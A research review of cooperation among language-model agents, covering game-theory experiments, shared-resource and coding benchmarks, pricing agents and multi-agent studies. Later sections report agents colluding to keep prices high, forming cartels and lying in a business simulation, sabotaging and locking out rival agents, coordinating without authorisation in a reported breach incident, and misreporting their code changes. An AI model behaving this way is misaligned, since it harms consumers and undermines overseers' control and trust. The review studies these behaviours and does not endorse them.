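*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that language models cooperate better in some games than in others. Several models, including GPT-4, played ten-round games with two players and two choices each. The models did well in games from the prisoner's dilemma family and poorly in the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to meet but prefer different places.

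A model can score well in the prisoner's dilemma without showing restraint, because it also does well by defecting against a defector. GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, much like a player using the grim trigger strategy.

In the battle of the sexes, GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its favourite, even against a partner that simply alternated. In the earlier example of the two pubs, alternating earns Alice and Bob 15 each per evening on average, while each sticking to their own favourite earns them 2. GPT-4 could predict the alternating partner's next choice when asked, but did not act on the prediction. When Akata and colleagues prompted it to predict the partner's choice before making its own, it began to alternate. The same prompt improved its coordination with people.

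This was a failure to take turns, and a stag hunt doesn't require turn-taking. How well a model takes turns may therefore not predict whether it will choose stag or hare.

### Stag hunts with language models

In stag hunts, language models have ranged from never cooperating to cooperating almost perfectly. Madmoun and Lahlou used groups of four, in which the stag escaped unless everyone hunted it, and in some groups let each player broadcast one word before choosing. *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) assigned personalities to copies of a small model and had them play in pairs. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) put ten copies of one model in a group and allowed no messages.

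Two other studies used newer models. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had copies of a model choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how models play the game when they are told that their partner makes decisions in a similar way and when they are not.

| Study | Players | Payoffs: joint stag / hare / failed stag | Result |
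|---|---|---|---|
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 4 different models, 3 rounds | 10 / 3 / 0 | 0% cooperation |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 2 pairs, each from one model family | 10 / 3 / 0 | 52.2% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, one-word messages | 4 different models | 10 / 3 / 0 | 96.7% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, one-word messages | 2 pairs, each from one model family | 10 / 3 / 0 | 100% |
| Qiu | 2 copies of Llama-3.2-3B, 20 rounds | 5 / 3 or 1 / 0 | 52.7% |
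| Kundu and colleagues, no similarity signal | 2 players, 5 models tested, 1 round | Hare always pays 3, failed stag 0 | High cooperation |
| Ilami and Heydari | 10 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, 20 rounds | 20 / 12 / 0 | "Near-optimal" |
| Liu and colleagues, accurate reports | 2 copies, 7 models tested, up to 4 rounds | 4 / 2 / 0 | Payoffs close to the maximum of 4 |

In Qiu's game, a hare hunter gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. In the other four studies, a hare hunter gets the same reward whatever its partner does.

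### Why do the results disagree?

The belief threshold, which largely predicted what simple learners did, doesn't explain these differences. Madmoun and Lahlou's players needed to be about 67% sure of each of the other three, and the mixed groups never cooperated without messages. Ilami and Heydari's groups did much better with the same payoffs as the earlier ten-agent example, in which each agent must be about 94.5% sure of each of the others.

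The instructions probably explain part of the difference between these results. Madmoun and Lahlou told each player that its sole objective was to maximise its own score, described hare as "the safe, low-risk outcome", and asked it to consider the risk that coordination would fail. Ilami and Heydari told players that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag. Liu and colleagues told players that their goal was to help the group reach the best equilibrium, so a model that hunted stag in that study was partly following an instruction.

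But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kundu and colleagues also told models to maximise their own points and still found high cooperation. Their models were newer and each had only one partner.

Liu and colleagues also removed much of the risk by having the agents choose in turn. When reports are accurate, a player that reports "stag" has already committed to it, so the second player in a pair knows what its partner chose and doesn't need to trust it. Only the first player takes a risk. The results for fully accurate reports come from pairs, because every group of three or five included at least one agent whose choice the experimenters secretly reversed.

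Larger groups coped well with a little corruption. In groups of five where three stag hunters were enough, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the program reversed one agent's choices. When it reversed four agents' choices, success fell to 12%, but the agents' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the drop therefore came from the reversals themselves, and a smaller part came from agents losing confidence in one another.

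Madmoun and Lahlou's results for groups that couldn't exchange messages suggest that similar models coordinate more easily. If the reported cooperation rate counts individual choices, no player in the mixed groups ever hunted stag, so these groups never tried to coordinate on it. In the groups of two same-family pairs, the average payoff of 17.9 over three rounds implies that about 45% of rounds ended with a stag. In the other rounds, only about one choice in eight was a failed attempt to hunt one. Players in these groups mostly chose the same action, though not always the better one. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of similarity from the habits of particular models, because a group without the most cautious model would also have done better.

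Qiu's figure of 52.7% mostly reflects the personalities he assigned. He used the sixteen types from the Myers-Briggs personality test and found average cooperation of 49.0% in the prisoner's dilemma, 52.7% in the stag hunt and 52.8% in the game of chicken. These averages are all close to 50%, even though the games have very different incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and "thinking" types 22%. Hiding the history of play barely changed the average in that game, but removing the personalities lowered it to 7.4%. The average payoff in the stag hunt implies that both partners hunted stag in about 32% of rounds, compared with the 28% that independent choices would have produced.

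Ilami and Heydari call their groups "near-optimal", which is too generous for the condition in which agents couldn't see one another's individual choices. They measured welfare as the sum of all agents' payoffs, with later rounds counting slightly less. The total would have been 2,566 if all ten agents had always hunted stag, and 1,540 if they had always hunted hare. The actual average was 2,082, which implies that the hunt succeeded in 53% to 80% of rounds, after the same discounting, depending on how many agents hunted stag in the failed rounds. When every agent could see every other agent's past choices, the average was 2,408, which implies success in 85% to 93% of rounds. This improvement wasn't statistically reliable across the 12 runs at each level of information.

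Ten copies of a small model all joined the hunt much of the time without exchanging messages. Ilami and Heydari required unanimity because the model coordinated too easily when fewer hunters were enough. Simple learners starting from random policies would almost never succeed under this rule.

### Why one word was enough

Cooperation in Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups rose from zero to 96.7% when players could send one-word messages. The players quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well, perhaps because they didn't name an action.

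The payoffs made these messages easy to believe. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, unlike the example stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. One-word messages might help less in a stag hunt that rewards deception.

Messages had mixed effects when the same researchers tried them in the public goods game with punishment. Each contributed token grew to 1.6 tokens, which the four players shared equally, so a contributor got back only 0.4 tokens for each one given. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of what players could give, but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Without punishment, contributions at those levels would have earned each player about 258 and 285 tokens over ten rounds. Punishing and being punished therefore cost each player about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them.

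In another version, each contributed token became four, and contributions rose from 55% to 100% with messages. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested this version with three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, whose contributions rose from 0% to 100%. Because a contributor gets back exactly what it gives, it loses nothing by contributing. The result therefore shows that the models could agree to be generous when they had nothing to lose, but leaves open whether messages can overcome a temptation to keep tokens. The reported payoff of 480 tokens is also hard to reconcile with full contributions, which should earn 800 over ten rounds without punishment.

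### What makes a model hold back?

Most newer models don't restrain themselves when a game has no later rounds. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma that Kundu and colleagues used (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), eight of nine models defected almost every time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which seemed to choose more or less at random.

Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, using scores from 0 to 100%, and many changed their behaviour in response. Six always defected at 0% and cooperated fully once the score reached somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its highest rate, but always defected at 100%.

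Suppose a partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability b, and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above 0.5. More generally, an agent has no reason to abandon mutual cooperation if

b ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

This fraction equals the minimum chance of another round that makes grim trigger an equilibrium. In both cases, an agent that defects is more likely to face defection from its partner, either in the same round or in later ones. When Kundu and colleagues made a partner's cooperation worth 3 points more, the required similarity fell from 50% to 20%. Three of the five models they tested cooperated almost fully once the similarity score reached a level between 10% and 30%.

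Evidential decision theorists accept this argument because an agent's choice is evidence about what a similar partner will do, but causal decision theorists reject it because the choice doesn't affect what the partner does. In their written reasoning, the models used the argument mainly to pursue their own points and rarely mentioned the total for both players.

The restraint that similarity scores produced was also fragile. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as measuring difference instead of similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, and Gemma 4 31B did so unless the difference was exactly 0%. In other tests, the researchers told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma largely ignored these meaningless scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

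Similarity scores mattered less in the stag hunt because most models already hunted stag without one. A low score made them more cautious, as it should if a dissimilar partner is less likely to hunt stag too. Claude was the most sensitive to the score. It hunted stag less often with any score below 80% than with no score, but still at least half the time.

The hardest game for these models was a three-player public goods game. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at high rates at similarity scores of 60% and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time, and Claude never did. Kundu and colleagues suggest that cooperation is less attractive here because, at 50% similarity, both partners follow an agent's lead only a quarter of the time.

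However, this explanation treats a restraint game as a joint action. Each contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to every player, so one partner's contribution is useful whether or not the other contributes. An agent that contributes loses 0.5 on its own contribution and gains 0.5 for each partner that does the same. With two partners, the average gain equals the similarity b, so contributing is again worthwhile when b is above 50%, as Kundu and colleagues' own theory confirms. The models contributed less than this calculation would justify, perhaps because they also treated the game as a joint action.

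### When agents watch one another

Ilami and Heydari's ten-agent groups also played a public goods game, with the same model and number of rounds as their stag hunt. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. A contributed token returned 0.5 to its giver and 5 to the whole group, so each agent earned more by keeping its tokens.

When agents had no information about individual group members, the group's welfare was 9,299, which corresponds to contributing about 66% of all tokens. When every agent could see what all the others had done, welfare fell to 5,514, which corresponds to about 29%. Agents tended to copy what they saw, and in this game low contributions spread.

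Observation can support restraint by letting agents identify and punish defectors. But these agents could not punish a defector individually, since withholding tokens harmed all nine other players equally. Seeing a defector therefore only gave them an example to follow.

Which agents could observe each other also affected welfare in the public goods game and two other games with conflicting incentives. With the number of observation links held at 40, welfare was lowest when the agents formed two close-knit communities with only a weak connection between them, at 13 to 33% below the best arrangement. In the stag hunt, the arrangement made no statistically reliable difference.

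### Sharing a resource

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave language models a restraint problem that depends on foresight as well as incentives. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes, and the fish left after each month's catch double in quantity, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if the agents take much more, the fish die out.

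Most of the models tested in 2024 exhausted the resource, and even the best preserved it in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other helped a great deal, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. In those cases the agents did not knowingly choose short-term gain over the group's future, and models that plan better might avoid the problem without being any less selfish. The models are also old, so their failure rate is no guide to how current ones would behave.

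A more recent study, *Worse Together* (2026), compared separate agents, each serving its own user, with a single coordinator serving everyone, in four simulated environments. The separate agents often did worse, but the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the model and the environment. Similar situations arise in practice when researchers share a computing budget or personal assistants arrange a group booking.

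Users who compete for a shared resource may overuse it, but *Worse Together* also lists failures of joint work among the causes of poor performance: agents participated less and less, left work unfinished, or never received or acted on a request. An agent could restrain itself perfectly and still cause all of these failures. Appointing a team lead or adding guidance could restore performance in controlled settings, but independent users may have neither. Anthropic has also found in its own experiments that agents with incompatible goals can get into turf wars.

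### Writing code together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested joint work on 652 practical tasks. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same piece of software. They work on separate copies but can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and tests both features. The agents succeed only if the changes fit together and both features work.

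The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so the agents could always succeed in principle. But in 77% of tasks, the obvious ways to implement the two features conflict, often because both change the same lines. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and has to learn about the other from its partner.

Working in pairs, agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that had to build both features. Across all five models, working in pairs lowered success by an average of 30%. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, probably because agents succeed at nearly all of the easy tasks and few of the hard ones, with or without a partner.

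Messages made the two sets of changes less likely to conflict when merged, but they did not raise the overall success rate. Agents that avoid editing the same lines can still make incompatible assumptions about how the program works. Khatua and colleagues identify three main causes of failure:

- Messages were often vague, inaccurate or too late to be useful, and agents left direct questions unanswered.
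- Agents broke their commitments, for instance by ignoring an agreed division of the code or claiming to have made changes that their partner couldn't check.
- Agents misjudged what their partners knew or planned, so they duplicated work or overwrote each other's changes.

Occasionally, pairs did well by dividing up roles, assigning parts of the code to each agent, or negotiating a plan.

An agent in CooperBench gains nothing by breaking its word, because a failed merge makes both agents fail. It also has no safe alternative comparable to hunting hare. The agents' failures therefore come from poor communication and planning, not from greed or fear of being let down. They resemble the failures of the grid-world hunters that both wanted the stag but couldn't catch it.

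Part of the loss also comes from dividing up information that a single agent has in full. Human programmers would face the same difficulty, and the comparison with a single agent doesn't measure how well they would handle it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so the 25% figure doesn't measure what current agents can do.

### Which comparisons support a gap?

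The most useful comparisons come from studies in which the same models played both kinds of game. The table shows the share of tokens contributed for public goods games, the estimated share of successful rounds for Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, and cooperation rates for the rest.

| Study and condition | Restraint | Joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues, one round, no similarity signal | About 0% for most models | High |
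| Qiu, pairs with personalities | 49% | 53% |
| Ilami and Heydari, no observation | 66% | 53–80% |
| Ilami and Heydari, full observation | 29% | 85–93% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, no messages | 48% | 0% |
| Madmoun and Lahlou, one-word messages | 71% | 97% |

Only the mixed groups without messages clearly restrained themselves more readily than they coordinated. Even in that comparison, the games differed in more than the kind of cooperation. The public goods game lasted ten rounds and allowed punishment, while the stag hunt lasted three and required all four players to take part. When each player sent a single word, the groups coordinated more readily than they restrained themselves.

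Kundu and colleagues' result is in the opposite direction and is consistent with the equilibrium analysis of a single round. Ilami and Heydari's groups cooperated about equally in both games when they knew little about one another, and cooperated much more in the joint-action game only once they could watch one another. Qiu's averages are too close, and depend too much on the assigned personalities, to support a gap in either direction.

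The other studies lack one side of the comparison between restraint and joint action. Akata and colleagues compared the prisoner's dilemma with taking turns, GovSim had no comparable joint-action task, and CooperBench compared pairs of agents with single agents. The poor results in CooperBench do show that agreeing to cooperate can be much easier than actually cooperating, so a model that readily answers "stag" in a one-line game may still be unable to carry out a joint task.

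Differences between models can also be larger than differences between games. In Malenfant's warning game, which is a stag hunt, success ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the model. His experiments with automatically rewritten prompts come closer to measuring learning than any comparison in the table, but the results were too inconsistent to settle the question.

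## Which kinds of cooperation have AI agents reached without being designed to?

A researcher who asks a model to choose between "stag" and "hare" has already decided which choice counts as cooperation. Agents that set prices or share a code repository have no such list of options, and the people who deployed them may not expect them to cooperate.

Cooperation that was "not designed" may be uninstructed, unrewarded or untrained. It is uninstructed if nobody asked the agents for it. It is unrewarded if nobody scored or paid them for cooperating as such, even if it helped them earn a reward for something else. It is untrained if nothing in their earlier training taught them to do anything similar. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) follows a definition of algorithmic collusion that requires only the absence of "human design to produce those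 outcomes", which leaves open what the agents learned in training.

The simulated Q-learning sellers that kept prices high met all three conditions, because they started with no knowledge of markets and were rewarded only for their own profits. It is hard to show that a language model's cooperation is untrained, because its training data includes text about price wars and social norms, and developers rarely publish everything they trained a model to do.

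### Keeping prices high

Fish and colleagues had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Before each choice, an agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without suggesting that it avoid price wars or punish its rival. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

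High prices in this market require restraint. Under the paper's demand formula, two firms that both charge the monopoly price of 1.92 earn 33.75 each per period. If one cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 and its rival about 20. If both charge the competitive price of 1.47, each earns about 22.

Fish and colleagues ran the agents 21 times under each of two prompts, and the agents settled above the competitive price under both. The prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales led to an average price of 1.69. The prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

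The agents seem to have held back from cutting prices partly because they expected retaliation. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues reset the runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which led to substantially higher prices. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, which looks more like collusion than a failure to notice that undercutting is profitable. But the plans mentioned price wars so rarely that concern about them is probably only part of the explanation.

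The agents did not respond to incentives quite as repeated-game theory predicts. When Fish and colleagues told them that early profit was preferable to later profit, which should weaken restraint, the average price hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689). The agents even became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

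The agents were not told to avoid price wars, and their only reward for restraint was each firm's own profit. They may have learned the restraint in training. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training makes it avoid price wars.

### Similar sellers and simple warnings

Similar agents may find it easier to keep prices high because each can predict the other's response. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that identical, patient agents sustained high prices and that most differences between agents lowered those prices. Differences in model size could instead help keep prices high, with the larger model setting a high price and the smaller one following.

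*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion, and that which models were present mattered more. Markets where two of the four sellers were GPT models all failed to settle on stable prices, while mixtures of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models settled as reliably as markets that used only one of the three.

The evidence on warnings is also mixed. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices below the competitive level, almost down to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's prices but left them above the competitive level. Making sellers expect to pay damages, or adding an active new competitor, worked better.

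Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested larger markets. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

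In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so one of eight equal sellers could take almost eight times its usual sales by slightly undercutting the rest. Even if a permanent price war followed, undercutting would be more profitable than keeping the shared price unless the chance of another round was at least 7/8, compared with 2/3 for three sellers. But sellers can also match prices at the competitive level, and Anthropic gives no price levels for the version without a private channel, so that version is weaker evidence of restraint than the experiments with two firms.

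Agents failed to show restraint elsewhere in the same study. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

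### Have real sellers done the same?

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting the software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

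Clark and Ershov (2023) estimated the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted the software. After adoption, stations in those markets were more likely to respond immediately when a competitor cut its price, but no more likely to follow an increase. German price disclosure rules gave the software access to every competitor's price, so a station that undercut its rivals could expect a fast response.

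Nobody published a list of the stations using the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations qualified. Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to estimate the software's effect.

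The estimates also changed between versions of the study. Assad's 2020 working paper gave an average increase of 9%, and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. Both versions showed an increase, but its size evidently depends on the method.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that margins rose gradually over a couple of years, about as long as collusion took to develop among human sellers in an earlier study, so the slow rise doesn't show whether the software or the managers learned to hold back. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved, and they could not observe which algorithms competitors used. If rival stations bought the same software, its vendor could have helped to coordinate them. It is therefore unclear whether the restraint arose without instruction.

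### How did 1,000 agents come to agree?

Agents have also settled on shared conventions. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) started half of a group of agents on one meaningless option, such as the letter "k", and half on another, such as "z". They then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current choice, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no instruction to agree and no reward for agreeing.

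Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. Suppose 60% of agents support an option, so that m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the majority stays about the same size. At β = 3.75, it does so about 82% of the time, so the majority grows.

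For the whole group to agree within a reasonable time, β must be above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, so the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

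The evidence for groups of that size is weaker than the headline figure suggests. De Marzo and colleagues timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000, and they based Claude's result on its measured majority force. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so these limits don't apply to current ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that the limits come from agents failing to notice a slight majority in a long list. Agents recognised a 75% majority at every group size.

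In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name as their partner, but not for agreement across the whole group. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and each agent remembered only its last few meetings. Groups of 24 still usually settled on one of ten names by about the fifteenth round, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

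In one version with two names, agents kept a name after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. This habit was enough to spread a convention. The agents' training text probably included similar situations, so neither study shows that the behaviour was untrained.

### Why agreement without risk is the easy case

If two conventions are equally good and every mismatch is equally bad, the belief threshold is 0.5, so an agent does well to follow any majority, however small. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the agents had nothing to lose, and their only information was what other agents chose.

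Following a majority is much less useful in the example stag hunt, where hunting stag is the better choice only if more than six in seven partners also hunt stag. A group that always copied the majority could just as easily settle on hare as on stag.

The University of Konstanz's press release on the 2026 version of De Marzo's study in *Science Advances*, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, reports that the team later found that groups of individually well-behaved agents could also agree on wrong decisions. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show "a basic ingredient", not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

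### Searching for flaws and building a game

In one experiment in Anthropic's study, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Agents based on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 for agents that each searched an assigned section of code alone.

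The comparison overstates the advantage of teamwork, because the team used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and around half of its findings were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. Within the same core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. But they shared only 12 findings, so using both found more than either did alone.

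The forum and peer review were part of the design, so this cooperation was partly instructed, but the agents decided for themselves to build tools and to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The work was also easy to divide. An agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another's finding, so the agents' contributions were more separable than in a stag hunt, where one hunter who leaves can ruin the hunt for the rest.

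Building a game made the agents depend on one another much more. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game, again with a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic tried simply telling them to form teams, giving them specific roles, and appointing one agent as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were poor.

The models differed more in how they worked together:

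- Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, and most never became part of the game.
- Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files and sharing very little code.
- Sonnet 5 was the exception. Its agents shared a good deal of code and still got most of their changes accepted.

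Most of the newer models had therefore learned to keep out of one another's way more than to work together, even though their instructions asked for teamwork. Sonnet 5 did both, but its game was no better.

Another test had groups of four agents pool their information before choosing between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the right one became clear only if agents contributed facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, while Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and other models' groups 17 to 36%. The agents had no conflict of interest, so most groups failed because they did not share or use the decisive information.

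### Three agents with incompatible goals

Anthropic also asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about one another at first. In every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end within the four hours. Agents based on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful.

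A truce is a form of mutual restraint, because each agent gives up the chance to finish its own task to the others' detriment. But arranging one also takes joint action. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions, and the agents with the slower versions gave way. No one had told the agents to make these truces, which went against the task each had received. It is unknown what in Mythos 5's training made them so common.

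### Does training as a sub-agent teach cooperation?

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reported that in mid-2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated on a large scale, although the company had intended them to work separately. Nobody had instructed them to coordinate, but their training may have contributed.

Developers increasingly train models to work as sub-agents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating model called an orchestrator. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes this training played an important role in making its agents defer to others. A sub-agent rewarded for doing what another agent asks may learn to follow such requests in general, including those from agents with no authority over it. It also gets plenty of practice at successful joint work, which independent learners rarely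 achieve by chance.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's investigation also found that some models had received rewards after solving tasks in unintended ways, which may have reinforced behaviour that contributed to the incident. So the models were not instructed to coordinate, but their training may have partly rewarded it.

Little about this kind of training is public. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the most openly documented commercial example. Moonshot trained an orchestrator to run up to 100 sub-agents and penalised it for creating parallel work that brought no real progress. This is a form of credit assignment, but the published account concerns the orchestrator and doesn't show whether the sub-agents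 became more willing to cooperate elsewhere.

Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. The company probably uses similar training but has not confirmed it. If agents without such training behave the same way, they may have learned from other tasks that coordination is generally useful, which Anderson would find more worrying.

A comparison between otherwise similar models trained with and without sub-agent tasks would help settle the question. A similar comparison exists for restraint between sellers. In Vending Bench Arena, where AI agents run competing businesses, Claude models lied to others and, without being instructed to, formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

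### What did the successful cases have in common?

The table compares the main cases. A dash means that dividing the work was not part of the task.

| Case and result | Messages | Visible behaviour | Near-identical agents | Divisible work | Cheap failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-firm pricing: prices stayed high | No | Yes | Usually | – | Yes |
| Public listings: sellers matched prices | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
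| German petrol: margins rose | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | – | Probably |
| Job queue: agents flooded it | No | Not reported | Yes | – | No |
| Arbitrary options: groups agreed | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Flaw search: agents specialised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Game building: only Sonnet 5 shared code successfully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Incompatible goals: truces varied | Yes | Partly | Yes, except for goals | No | No |

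Agents kept prices high and settled on conventions without exchanging messages because they could see and respond to what others did. A seller that keeps its price high while a rival undercuts it loses some sales, but it can lower its price in the next round. Agents building a game together also needed to know what the others planned to do and how their code would work.

Near-identical agents can predict one another, but they also make the same mistakes. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the project the same name. This tendency to make the same choices helps agents settle on a common price but hurts them when they need to take different roles.

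In most of the successful cases, agents lost little if they failed, and the work in the flaw search was also easy to divide. The truces are an exception, because an agent that stopped fighting alone could lose its work to the others, yet almost all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. The cases differ in too many ways to say which condition matters most, and Anthropic chose its examples to illustrate problems.

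Incidents reported outside experiments are an even more selective sample. People report cooperation that causes harm or surprise, and seldom report agents that didn't cooperate when they could have. Nobody knows how many groups of agents had the opportunity, so the number of incidents can't be used to calculate a rate for either kind of cooperation. It also can't show which kind is more common, because a large group of agents acting together is easy to recognize once someone finds it, while sellers that hold back from undercutting one another may look like an ordinary market.
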